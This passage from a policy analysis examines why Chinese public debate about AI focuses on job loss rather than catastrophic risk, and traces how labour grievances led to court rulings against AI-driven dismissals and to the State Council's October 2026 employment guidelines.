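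Censors have removed articles in which writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019. More recently she warned that big data surveillance and a proposed national internet ID would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Wang also describes how police questioned a man who had dressed as a surveillance camera for a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023.

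None of these examples concerns catastrophic risk. Lao and the man in the costume objected to what the state does with AI, and the articles about foreign tools challenged the state's control of the internet. They show censors protecting the government and its policies, not suppressing fear of AI itself.

*Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times report by Vivian Wang that also appeared in The Star (2026), describes how censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes after the crashes drew wide attention online. People who never hear about such crashes may trust the technology more.

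Yaqiu Wang concedes that people can complain about job loss and scams, especially if they frame their complaints as calls for responsible governance. Censorship alone could therefore explain why the Chinese public talks about jobs and not about catastrophe only if censors were stricter about catastrophe. It is hard to see why they would be, since layoffs are more likely than posts about superintelligence to bring angry crowds onto the street.

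### What Chinese media publish about an AI catastrophe

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) suggests that censors largely leave Chinese media coverage of Western AI warnings alone. It draws on 61 mainland sources that discussed four well-known essays about superintelligent AI, including "AI 2027", a scenario in which the United States and China race to build it, and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic.

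All four essays appeared to be freely accessible in mainland China. About 85 percent of the sources summarised them without taking a position, and the fellow found most of the coverage serious and sympathetic. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car that has already gone over a cliff.

Chinese writers did cut political content. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it, and only 18 percent of those on Amodei's essay did. The financial site Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of that essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities".

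The fellow thinks that most of these cuts were self-censorship, because the originals are available and some sources discuss China openly. Some writers may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. They removed the passages about the Party but kept the ones about the end of humanity, which suggests that fear of AI was not the forbidden subject.

A collection of surviving articles cannot show how many others censors deleted. The articles also reached only a small share of the public. "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each probably reached more than a million people through this coverage, in a country with 700 million users of generative AI.

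State media have carried such warnings too. On September 10, 2026, the state news site Guangming Online ran a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, according to a translation in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026). In mid-November, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, *Trump on superintelligence* reports (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though the journal did not call for slowing AI down.

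### Complaint without organisations

Wang's point about missing organisations is more convincing than her point about censorship. In the United States, digital rights groups, unions, environmental activists, parents and lawyers put pressure on AI companies. Since Xi came to power in 2012, the Chinese government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. China also has no independent unions and hardly any investigative journalists to openly challenge the state and big technology companies, so people can complain online but have few ways to act together.

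This could explain why there is no campaign about catastrophe even if many people think a catastrophe is possible. It may also help explain why complaints about jobs survive, though Wang does not make this argument. Programmers know from their own experience when they have lost their jobs, but most people will hear about loss of control over AI only if somebody works to publicise it. Without campaigners, people would therefore talk about it much less than about layoffs.

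Experts can partly fill the gap. Fu found that Chinese leaders were increasingly taking account of experts who criticised the rush into AI, including an economist who said some local governments now see traditional industry as a sign of being outdated. But these experts were advising the government on how to develop AI well, not asking the public to put pressure on the government.

The state also deals with some harms before anyone can organise around them. Wang notes that it can move quickly against chatbots that foster emotional dependency, a problem American parents have sued over. This may remove some grievances, but it leaves the state to decide which harms to address.

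### How officials and founders talk about AI

Official documents have long presented AI as a tool of national development. The government's 2017 plan links it to productivity, national power and "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts this with the White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights, which focused on how automated systems might violate people's rights. Xi has told the Chinese industry to "prioritise practical application". The Star reports that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

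The effect of these messages is hard to separate from the effect of the products. Most leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away money and luxury cars to attract users. Bai Guo, a professor at the China Europe International Business School in Shanghai, told Vivian Wang that people like AI because it already helps them with many things. Indonesians are about as excited about AI without the Chinese government's messages, so optimism does not require propaganda. Propaganda could still influence which dangers people think about.

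Official Chinese warnings about AI mostly concern dangers other than catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. He began with political security and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest, according to Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Cyberattacks came second, and the essay did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*.

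Chinese company leaders have also said much less than American ones about AI transforming or ending civilisation. Elon Musk has predicted that AI will make work optional and money irrelevant. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. When journalists ask Wang Xingxing why his company, Unitree, makes humanoid robots, he says they make money.

Yaqiu Wang calls this an "I know my place" mentality and thinks founders learned it from what happened to others. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for years after he criticised financial regulators. More recently, the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, and eventually blocked the sale. Channing Lee, of the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, adds that a model that produces politically sensitive content can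 endanger a developer's business, which is a more immediate worry for developers than catastrophe.

If founders' silence matters, it is probably because people have reason to pay attention when the head of an AI company says its product might kill everyone. Such a warning seems to go against the company's interests. Americans have heard it from several companies for years, while Chinese people have rarely heard it from their own.

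The contrast weakened in 2026. An essay published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy cites Liang and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as evidence that laboratory leaders in both countries now talk more openly about artificial general intelligence. Chinese laboratory leaders also discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the concept "a very plain idea". Powerful AI is evidently a permitted topic. jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies believe AI can match people but do not yet believe it can far surpass them. If so, they say little about extinction partly because they do not expect it.

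### Confidence that the state could pull the plug

Lily Kuo of the New York Times gives another reason for calm in an article that The Straits Times also published as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Researchers in Silicon Valley fear an AI that nobody can stop, but Kuo writes that the response in Beijing could be to cut the power, black out the internet and round up whoever was responsible.

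Many people in China find it almost unthinkable that the Party could lose control of a technology, according to a summary of Kuo's article by the Ukrainian news site ZN.UA. They have seen the Party bring the internet under control and, during the pandemic, lock down cities and track hundreds of millions of people. The technology writer Afra Wang told Kuo that the authorities can switch off a city's electricity or take away someone's phone. She asked how anyone could convince a Party with that much physical power that a program inside a computer was frightening.

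Her question was about the Party's confidence, which the public may or may not share. Evidence from ordinary people is limited, but some parents told Vivian Wang they were comfortable letting their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit models that produced anything harmful.

Afra Wang, a writer who works in Silicon Valley, also appears in Vivian Wang's report and Yaqiu Wang's essay. Three widely read explanations of Chinese attitudes therefore draw on her, which makes them less independent than they look.

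Unlike censorship, confidence in the state could explain why people fear job loss more than catastrophe. A government that can cut off a city's electricity seems able to stop a rogue machine. But the same government tells employers to adopt AI faster, so programmers cannot count on it to protect their jobs. This fits the "last bus" argument in Qian (2026), *Boarding China's Last Bus*, which includes the belief that the state will not rescue people who fall behind.

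It also fits the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, in which Chinese respondents agreed more that "uncontrolled" AI could threaten human survival than that people risk losing control over their lives to AI. A better test would be to ask people whether the government could stop a dangerous system, then compare how worried those who say yes and those who say no are.

This confidence may be misplaced. China's pandemic controls held the virus back for almost three years, but they failed against the more contagious Omicron variant in late 2022. Many Chinese AI models can be downloaded by anyone, and the authorities could not shut down every copy from one place. They would also have to notice the problem in time, yet as of September 2026 Chinese law did not require companies to test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to Taiwan's Central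 News Agency.

### Distrust of American warnings

Chinese reactions to the American debate of September 2026 were mostly hostile or indifferent. That month, several American AI leaders called for slower development, and Amodei proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

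Amodei also wrote in the Financial Times that democracies should keep their lead over authoritarian countries while they slowed down, partly by not selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Sarah Sun, who founded an AI safety community in Shanghai, told Kuo that such statements make warnings about AI look more like a pretext for containing China. Sun works on AI safety herself, and her criticism is of the people giving the warnings more than of the warnings themselves.

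Others are more cynical. Kuo reports that Chinese media accuse American companies of "fear marketing" to protect their position. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, that went viral that month. Liu wrote that future society might become either communist or like Cyberpunk 2077, a video game in which corporations dominate a divided society. He cut short his description of communism because he feared it would not pass the censors. He thought Anthropic would bring about the Cyberpunk future, and compared its control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Most online comments supported him, and some called Amodei's warnings alarmist.

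Liu feared both losing his job and what AI would do to society, yet he rejected the American safety movement. He expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year and felt he had no choice but to keep building it, because other companies would do so anyway. He blamed particular companies for the danger, and his remedy was to give everyone cheap access to AI.

Irene Zhang, who wrote the ChinaTalk article about Liu, thinks many Chinese observers cannot believe that Americans like Amodei are sincere. She once explained to a Chinese man who works around AI that Amodei thinks democracy is better than authoritarianism and AI will bring enormous power, so democracies must stay ahead. The man thought this was too simple to be Amodei's real motive. Zhang says political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a hidden motive in company accounts and opinion polls.

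Distrust is a good explanation for why Chinese people reject calls to slow down, but a weaker one for why catastrophe had no popular following in 2024, because the hostility grew so much in 2026. AI Frontiers found that Chinese coverage of Amodei's essay in January 2026 was friendly, and one popular account called him "gentle and elegant". Self-censorship may have contributed to the friendly tone, since most of that coverage left out his views on China. By September, many people in Chinese technology circles were calling him an enemy.

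People can also distrust Western warnings about AI and still believe that AI is dangerous. Chen Qingrui's September article in the Global Times, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), reported Chinese experts' criticism of American fearmongering under a subheading warning that no winner can escape AI risks. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) likewise objects to American talk of "winning the AI race" because it gets in the way of cooperation on safety.

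Climate policy offers a precedent for overcoming such distrust. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers reached a turning point in the late 2000s and now genuinely believe that climate change is dangerous. He concludes that they will take AI safety seriously only when they see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. However, climate change had already begun to do visible damage, which makes it easier to adopt as a domestic concern than AI risk.

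Many people may have no view of American motives. Jie Cai, whom the Russian site Life.ru identifies as a Tsinghua researcher, told Kuo that most people in the Chinese industry pay no attention to the warnings. Cai said they think AI is still at a very early stage and care mainly about capability and innovation.

### The claim about Chinese traditions

Some writers offer cultural explanations. The Straits Times introduced Kuo's article with a summary, labelled "AI generated", that describes Chinese culture as seeing AI "as a part of nature, not a destructive force". An article in Asia Times contrasts Western alarm with a Chinese assumption that technology must serve the common good through careful governance. The first claim is about philosophy or religion, while the second closely resembles the Chinese government's own statements.

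The popular film *The Wandering Earth 2* features a murderous computer, which counts against the idea that Chinese culture cannot imagine destructive AI. Chinese scientists also do not seem to need a foreign philosophy to worry about AI. Logogram's account of Huang Tiejun's work includes a list of dangers he gave in 2021, which would be familiar to any Western researcher.

Taiwan provides a rough test because it shares the mainland's language and many of its religious and philosophical traditions. If these made people calm about AI, Taiwanese answers should resemble mainland ones. In the nine-country survey, however, Taiwanese answers were much closer to American ones on whether people risk losing control over their lives to AI. On whether uncontrolled AI could threaten human survival, they were about three-fifths of the way from mainland answers to American ones. Taiwanese people closely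 resembled mainlanders only in their hope that AI would help with existential threats.

Worry about jobs also differs within East Asia. In the S&P Global poll, South Koreans were more worried than Chinese respondents. The poll did not measure views of nature, but it shows that a shared region or heritage is a poor guide to attitudes to AI. Asking the same questions about catastrophe in Japan and Singapore would give a fuller test.

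Traditions also change slowly, while worry about harm from AI rose markedly between the Academy of Social Sciences' surveys of 2019 and 2023.

History may explain more than ancient philosophy does. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces Chinese attitudes to the role of science in rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse, and to the Party's belief that it must manage an unstable society. This history would make people hopeful about technology and used to state supervision of it. Unlike an explanation based on a timeless view of nature, it also allows for different attitudes in Taiwan, which has had a different government since 1949.

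### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about groups that researchers could study.

| Explanation | Chinese people living abroad | Private talk in China | Other censored countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | More worried, and more open about it | Much more worry than in public | Similar quiet about catastrophe |
| No independent organisations | Some join existing campaigns | Some worry, but little action | Complaints without campaigns |
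| Official messages | Less optimistic the longer they are away | As optimistic as in public | Optimistic where the state promotes AI |
| Confidence in the state | More worried if they trust the new government less | As calm as in public | Calm only where the state seems strong |
| Distrust of American warnings | Depends on how far they trust American companies | Open suspicion of American motives | Similar where people distrust the United States |
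| Cultural tradition | Still calm | As calm as in public | No pattern, but Taiwan and Singapore are calm |

Hardly any of these predictions have been tested directly. The evidence on private talk is limited to scattered conversations, such as Cai's account of colleagues who pay no attention and Zhang's chat with a man who suspected a hidden motive. Both sound more like indifference or suspicion than concealed dread. Anonymous surveys show more concern than public debate does, as the censorship explanation predicts, but this would also happen if people never thought about the subject until a pollster raised it. A list experiment could help measure preference falsification about AI, but nobody seems to have run one.

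Evidence about Chinese people abroad is even thinner. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) describes deep cynicism about human nature and nationalism rooted in past humiliation. It draws largely on the writer's parents and other immigrants of their generation in the United States. If such attitudes survive emigration, access to uncensored news may not be enough to make people trust American warnings. But the writer calls these impressions "intuitions and anecdotes", and they are not about how much immigrants fear AI. Researchers could put Corvino and Li's questions to Chinese students at foreign universities and compare their answers with those from Peking and Tsinghua, though students who leave may differ from those who stay.

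No study seems to compare China with other censored countries on catastrophic risk. Vietnam would be a useful case, since it also has a ruling communist party and strict censorship. Taiwan is the most informative comparison for now, and it supports the political explanations over the cultural one. It cannot show which political explanation is right, because Taiwan differs from the mainland in its media, organisations and government.

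The Qiushi article may help to distinguish these explanations. If official messages shape opinion, Chinese respondents should express more worry about human survival in surveys taken after November 2026, provided other state media repeat the warning. If distrust of Americans is the main obstacle, people who dismissed Amodei's warning should find it more credible from a Party journal. But people who are confident in the state might hardly react, because they would assume the Party is controlling the danger.

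## How job fears have moved regulators and courts

Chinese workers cannot vote out their government or form independent unions, but their complaints about AI have affected policy. After the robotaxi dispute in Wuhan, officials held back robotaxis for several months. Courts and arbitrators have since ruled against employers who replaced staff with AI, and in October 2026 the State Council urged caution about using AI in labour-intensive industries. Most of these measures are guidance rather than law, and they offer displaced workers little new money.

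### From complaint to policy

ChinaTalk describes a slow back-and-forth in which the party-state lets some grievances rise, tests how widely people share them, and then takes a position. A complaint that succeeds usually goes through most of these steps:

1. **People make the grievance visible.** They post about it, petition an office, write to a city message board or talk to a journalist. A few go to arbitration or sue.
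2. **Officials notice.** Censors have to follow online discussion in order to control it, so the same system tells leaders what people are angry or afraid about, as Sheehan points out.
3. **Local authorities react.** They may answer the complaint, put pressure on the company or try to quiet the people complaining.
4. **State media change their tone.** Coverage that used to mock the worry begins to treat it as a problem for the government to solve.
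5. **Courts or arbitration panels publicise a representative case.** This is a dispute that shows how the authorities want others to decide similar ones.
6. **Ministries issue guidance.** It is often vague at first and becomes more precise, and sometimes binding, over several years.

The order can vary, and a complaint can stall at any step. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ChinaTalk that courts, prosecutors and police are all supposed to look for the educational value in a case and tell the public about it. When the state does not want attention on an issue, it can keep the case quiet.

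Public anger over the treatment of delivery riders led to new regulation before the current worries about AI. The process took about a year and began with a journalist rather than a union. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published an investigation into how delivery platforms' algorithms set time limits so tight that riders broke traffic rules to meet them. Readers were outraged, and state media criticised the platforms. According to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*, the government told platforms in the summer of 2021 to loosen the limits and ensure that riders earned at least the minimum wage. A second set of rules made companies file details of their recommendation algorithms with the authorities.

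Local governments also answer individual citizens fairly often. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon 2026) cites field experiments by researchers at UCLA and Hong Kong University in which 36 percent of local queries received a government response in China, compared with 22 percent in the United States. In such experiments, researchers typically pose as ordinary citizens, ask many local governments for information or help, and count the replies. Officials do not know they are being studied, so they have no reason to behave better than usual.

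These percentages count replies, so a polite refusal may count as much as real help. The gap between the countries is hard to interpret unless officials in both received similar requests through similar channels, because a question on a public message board puts more pressure on an official than a private email does. Researchers can learn more about officials' motives by randomly varying the message. If mentioning a planned protest makes officials reply more often, fear of unrest is part of their motive.

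### How Wuhan changed official thinking

Several influential members of China's AI policy community separately told Sheehan that the Wuhan dispute made officials take job displacement, and the public's fear of it, seriously. He is fairly confident they are right. However, the community is small, and its members could be repeating an explanation they heard from each other.

Officials' later actions are better evidence. Scanlon reports that the authorities froze approvals for new Baidu driverless vehicles, and the company's expansion into more cities, for several months in the second half of 2024. The drivers' complaint was probably not the only reason, because a robotaxi had also hit a pedestrian that July and regulators might have wanted to review the vehicles' safety. There are signs of similar pressure in food delivery. An industry representative told Scanlon in November 2025 that Meituan,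 China's largest food delivery platform, had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of human couriers.

Sheehan thinks the effect on officials was out of proportion to a short social media storm. This is partly why he finds the story that drivers organised a strike somewhat credible, since collective action over economic harm tends to get the Party's attention. The weak job market may also explain the officials' reaction. A 2025 central bank survey found public feeling about employment at a record low, so officials may have seen the dispute as an early sign of a much larger problem.

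State media had likened such worries to those of the Luddites, but ChinaTalk found that state-affiliated outlets too began to treat fear of automation as a legitimate problem and to encourage companies to retrain workers or keep them on for as long as possible.

### Official documents on AI and jobs

The first major national document to respond was AI Plus, about a year after the dispute. Others followed quickly.

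| Date | Document or announcement | What it added on AI and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI Plus | Assess employment risks and steer resources toward uses that create jobs |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework, second version | Demand for traditional labour will fall significantly |
| Autumn 2025 | National standard covering generative AI | General guidance on how to assess effects on employment |
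| January 2026 | Announcement by the human resources ministry | Promise of a policy document on AI and employment |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Address the effects of AI and other new technologies on employment |
| June 2026 | Five-year employment plan | Track how AI creates and destroys jobs |
| October 2026 | State Council guidelines | Use AI cautiously in labour-intensive industries and warn affected workers early |

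The governance framework became much more direct about jobs between its first and second versions. The first, from 2024, mentioned only that AI was changing industry and "traditional views on employment". The second, quoted by Sheehan, warned that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished" as capital, technology and data become more important.

In AI Plus, formally the *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, the State Council requested employment risk assessments. Sheehan at first expected nothing to come of them, but a standards group finalised guidance on them a couple of months later. Companies do not have to follow the guidance.

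In China, voluntary guidance can later become a binding rule. A 2021 regulation first required labels for AI-generated content, but officials hardly enforced it. Regulators revised the requirement several times and settled the details in autumn 2025. If employment assessments develop at the same speed, they could become a firm requirement around 2029, though this estimate rests on only one precedent.

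On January 27, 2026, while presenting its work report for 2025, the human resources ministry promised a policy document on responding to the impact of AI. *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (Li, 2026) describes the document as one of several meant to support key industries and groups of workers. Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* links it to the jobs clause in AI Plus. The document took almost nine months to appear.

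The State Council's employment plan for 2026 to 2030 orders monitoring of AI's effects on jobs. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs* calls this order a political hedge behind the country's AI build-out. The plan also promises to stabilise jobs in labour-intensive sectors such as textiles and construction, according to Reuters' *China issues five year employment plan vows to keep job market stable*. The plan's Chinese text, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), makes preventing large-scale unemployment the "bottom line" and links employment to the country's long-term stability.

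### The Beijing and Hangzhou cases

While ministries were drafting guidance, arbitrators and judges had to decide whether a company could dismiss someone because AI now did the job. The main legal question concerned Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law. It lets an employer end a contract, with 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay, if the "objective circumstances" behind the contract have changed so much that neither side can carry it out and they cannot agree on new terms.

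The first widely publicised case came from Beijing, where a worker named Liu collected map data for a technology company. The company moved this work to an automated AI system, abolished Liu's department and post, and ended Liu's contract. It argued that AI had materially changed the objective circumstances.

The arbitrator disagreed, because adopting AI was the company's own business decision. To count under Article 40, a change had to be unforeseeable and beyond the company's control, like a natural disaster or a change of government policy. The arbitrator ordered the company to pay Liu 791,815 yuan, about $114,000, for unlawful dismissal. Beijing's human resources bureau published the decision as a representative case in December 2025 and advised employers to try new contract terms, retraining or an internal transfer before dismissing anyone.

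State media described the case as a new benchmark that would give workers peace of mind, Stephen G. reports. A Xinhua commentary accused such employers of "offloading the normal risks of technological iteration onto the worker". The publicity mattered because a Chinese arbitration decision does not bind other panels. Scanlon's comparison of representative cases to the American system of precedent is rough. A Beijing lawyer cited by Stephen G. expected the decision to serve as a reference in the city and possibly influence panels elsewhere, especially in the north.

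The Hangzhou case went further through the legal system. The legal commentary *人工智能就业风险审查* (张, 2026) describes a worker named Zhou who supervised quality checks on large AI models at a financial technology company for 25,000 yuan a month. The company cited a technological upgrade and moved Zhou to an ordinary operations job at 15,000 yuan, a 40 percent pay cut. When the two sides could not agree, the company dismissed Zhou. It gave the real reason only during arbitration, when it said that AI could now do all the quality checking.

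Zhou's case went through arbitration and two levels of court. In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled that introducing AI was a voluntary business decision and not a major change in objective circumstances. It found the dismissal unlawful and awarded Zhou more than 260,000 yuan, a little over ten months of Zhou's old salary. ChinaTalk considers this ruling more important than the Beijing decision. Both decisions became representative cases.

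A case from Guangzhou suggests that judges also look at how the employer behaved. A company there began using AI to draw images and dismissed a graphic designer named Wei. The court noted that the company still employed designers in a broader role, had not offered Wei training in working with AI, and had negotiated only over severance pay. From the three cases, 张 concludes that an employer should be able to show that the job has permanently disappeared, that it tried every reasonable option for retraining or transferring the worker, and that it made a fair offer.

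It is not entirely clear how this list fits the main legal test. Good behaviour by a company, such as offering training, should save a dismissal under that part of Article 40 only if adopting AI can sometimes count as an objective change. Chinese law does not settle whether technological innovation can qualify. A company might also argue that it had no real choice because all its competitors had adopted AI. Sheehan doubts that the courts' approach would survive strong competitive pressure, and guesses that the authorities see it as a way to slow layoffs and buy time.

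Employers can also avoid the question by giving another reason for the dismissal. If they cite poor performance or a reorganisation, judges mostly examine whether the employer followed the correct procedure. 张 gives the example of a team of ten whose work three people can now do with AI. The job still exists, so it is hard to prove that AI replaced any one of the other seven. Companies that admit to replacing people with AI are therefore more likely to lose in court than those that disguise it. Employers can also reduce staff without dismissing anyone, by using short contracts or not replacing people who leave.

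Many workers never bring a case. According to Stephen G., commenters on Zhihu described a tedious process and a fear that an arbitration record would put off future employers. But a friend of Sheehan's said such cases were common and workers often used them successfully. Both may be right, because cases can be common even if most workers with a claim never bring one. Winning also doesn't guarantee a comparable job, and Zhou had spent more than a year looking for one without success.

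### The guidelines of October 2026

On October 23, 2026, the government published the document that the ministry had promised in January. Its full text, the State Council General Office's *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026), is dated October 16 and addressed to provincial governments and national ministries. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) counts 18 tasks in six areas. Many of them promote AI, for example by supporting start-ups, new occupations and university courses. Three are more protective:

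- **Pace.** Officials should favour AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In labour-intensive industries they should be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of its use, and keep the effect on workers as small as possible.
- **An unemployment buffer period.** The government encourages companies that introduce AI on a large scale to tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs.
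- **Risk assessment.** When officials review AI projects in fields where companies need permission to enter the market, they should also assess employment risks if the project could cause large job losses.

The call for slower adoption is the most surprising point, given China's ambitious targets for AI. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, says no authoritative policy-making body had made such a clear call before. He still thinks the guidelines strongly favour spreading AI, but with more time for workers to retrain.

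The buffer period had not appeared in a national policy document before, according to Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026). In March 2025 Liu Qingfeng, who runs the AI company iFlytek and sits in the national legislature, proposed a similar grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. The national version omits his timeframe. In September 2026 Jiangsu province adopted the buffer as something to explore, along with a minimum share of human workers in labour-intensive industries.

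Beijing News' *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026) describes a woman named Guo who translated and checked subtitles for short dramas until her employer gave all the work to AI. She negotiated one month to look for a new job while still working. The guidelines do not set a length or a wage for such a buffer, so a company could offer the same month, a year, or nothing. Even a long buffer would be of limited use to someone like Guo without training or a suitable vacancy.

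The risk assessments are similarly vague. The guidelines do not define a large loss of jobs, list the industries covered or set penalties. An older policy that was not specific to AI gives some idea of what an assessment could do. Under it, Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, had assessed the employment effects of 13 major projects by November 2025. Companies assessed themselves, and the human resources office reviewed the results, sometimes with outside experts. The county postponed one project, a platform for managing electricity supplies, partly because it would support few local jobs. An assessment can therefore delay a project, but the Tiantai case does not show that officials would stop a profitable one because it replaced too many people.

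The guidelines themselves do not require employers to do anything new. 张 expects ministries and local governments to turn the assessments into a practical requirement within one or two years, and advises companies to start keeping records of how AI affects jobs. Judges may also refer to the guidelines when deciding what a reasonable employer would do.

In November, officials and state newspapers explained the new policy. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, told reporters on November 3 that the government would more closely monitor the job losses that concerned "the people" and adapt social insurance to new kinds of work (祝 2026, *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措*). He also promised to expand AI Plus, starting with dangerous, dirty and exhausting work such as mining.

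Later in the month, *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能* (沈, 2026), a commentary in China Youth Daily, argued that controlling the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries does not limit innovation. On this view, spreading out job losses gives workers time to find the new jobs that AI creates, which may be in other regions and need different skills. The argument depends on enough new jobs appearing, because otherwise a slower pace only delays the losses.

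### AI companions

The rules on AI companions, which are chatbots with a human personality that people talk to as friends or partners, followed a similar path, but the concern was harm to children rather than workers. According to ChinaTalk, state media had promoted these chatbots as a sign of modernisation and a possible help in caring for the elderly. Official enthusiasm was still high a year or two before the rules appeared.

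A companion platform called Dream Island produced sexualised content harmful to minors, and the Shanghai authorities made the company correct it. Courts dealt with separate cases about AI pornography and imitations of real people. State media began to stress child protection. In 2026 regulators issued provisional measures on human-like AI services, limiting how minors can use AI companions.

These rules are firmer than anything employees have received so far, probably because they are easier to make. Restricting sexual content for children costs the economy little and hardly anyone will defend the content, whereas slowing automation raises employers' costs and conflicts with AI Plus. But these rules are weaker evidence of public influence, since officials already had reasons to control sexual content. ChinaTalk shows that policy changed after the harms became hard to ignore, but not how many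 people complained or whether their complaints caused the change.

### Welfare, local finances and retraining

Protecting workers from AI would be easier if the government were willing to pay higher unemployment benefits. Xi Jinping has repeatedly rejected what he calls "welfarism". In a 2021 speech he said that generous benefits in Latin American countries had created a group of lazy people. Some of his criticism is about promises that governments can't afford, so he might accept higher benefits if AI made the country much richer. Sheehan thinks Xi's objection is partly ideological, which would make a change less likely.

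Chinese experts have suggested more ambitious measures. Cai Fang, the labour economist, wants the government to spend more on social programmes, explore a universal basic income and subsidise work that people value but that machines could make uncompetitive. Lü Guoquan, a senior official of the national trade union federation, pointed to foreign ideas such as stopping companies from replacing more than 30 percent of workers in one position, or charging an extra tax of 0.5 to 3 percent to fund unemployment benefits. The October guidelines include none of these measures, but they promise full and prompt payment of existing unemployment insurance and encourage more gig workers to join the pension system.

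Local governments, which pay for many public services, are short of money. Stephen G. reports that some local civil servants were once promised at least six months' wages a year, and perhaps eight, but are now promised three, and perhaps six. Governments that cannot pay their own staff in full are unlikely to fund long retraining programmes.

An earlier programme for coal miners gives an idea of what helping workers displaced by AI could cost. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan to help an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers, or about 77,000 yuan each. Local governments were supposed to add a similar amount. In Wuhai, a coal city in Inner Mongolia, the help included early retirement and severance pay, new chemical plants provided other jobs, and no petitions were reported. If AI displaced 1 percent of China's roughly 730 million workers, the same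 central payment per person would cost about 560 billion yuan.

That comparison may exaggerate the need, because many office workers are young and could find other work more easily than miners in a one-industry city. But Wuhai's officials knew which other industry could hire people, an advantage that a city losing office jobs to AI might lack.

Retraining is the government's preferred answer to job loss, but many Chinese economists doubt it will be enough. In Farquharson's survey of their views, they worry about who would pay and whether enough new jobs will appear in time. One proposal is a "skills account" for each worker, funded by the state, the employer and the worker. State media promote jobs such as labelling data for AI models, but people on social media describe low pay, repetitive tasks and certificates that employers ignore. Some also expect AI to take over this work.

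The mismatch could be large at the retailer JD.com, which intends to train 700,000 manual workers to maintain and repair robots. 张 reports that only about 10,000 maintenance jobs are likely to be available, or one for every 70 trainees. The training may still help some of the others find work elsewhere.

The economists also fear a vicious circle in which companies replace workers to cut costs, the workers spend less, and weaker sales push companies to cut costs again. Better social insurance could break this circle by supporting people's spending. One economist warned that such reforms might take 10 to 20 years, by which time falling prices and weak demand could have become entrenched.

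Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, describes the problem as an "Engels' pause", after the period in early industrial Britain when output grew but wages hardly did. He thinks it will pass if the gains are shared, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. Cai told a conference that the effect on employment was still very uncertain and that the government should prepare for it in advance. If he is right about the uncertainty, better insurance is a safer choice than retraining for particular jobs, because it would help people whichever jobs disappeared.

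### Public opinion or fear of unrest

Chinese officials may have acted because many people were worried about their jobs, or because they feared street protests. The two motives are hard to separate, since widespread worry makes unrest more likely, but they lead to different expectations about who gets help and what kind.

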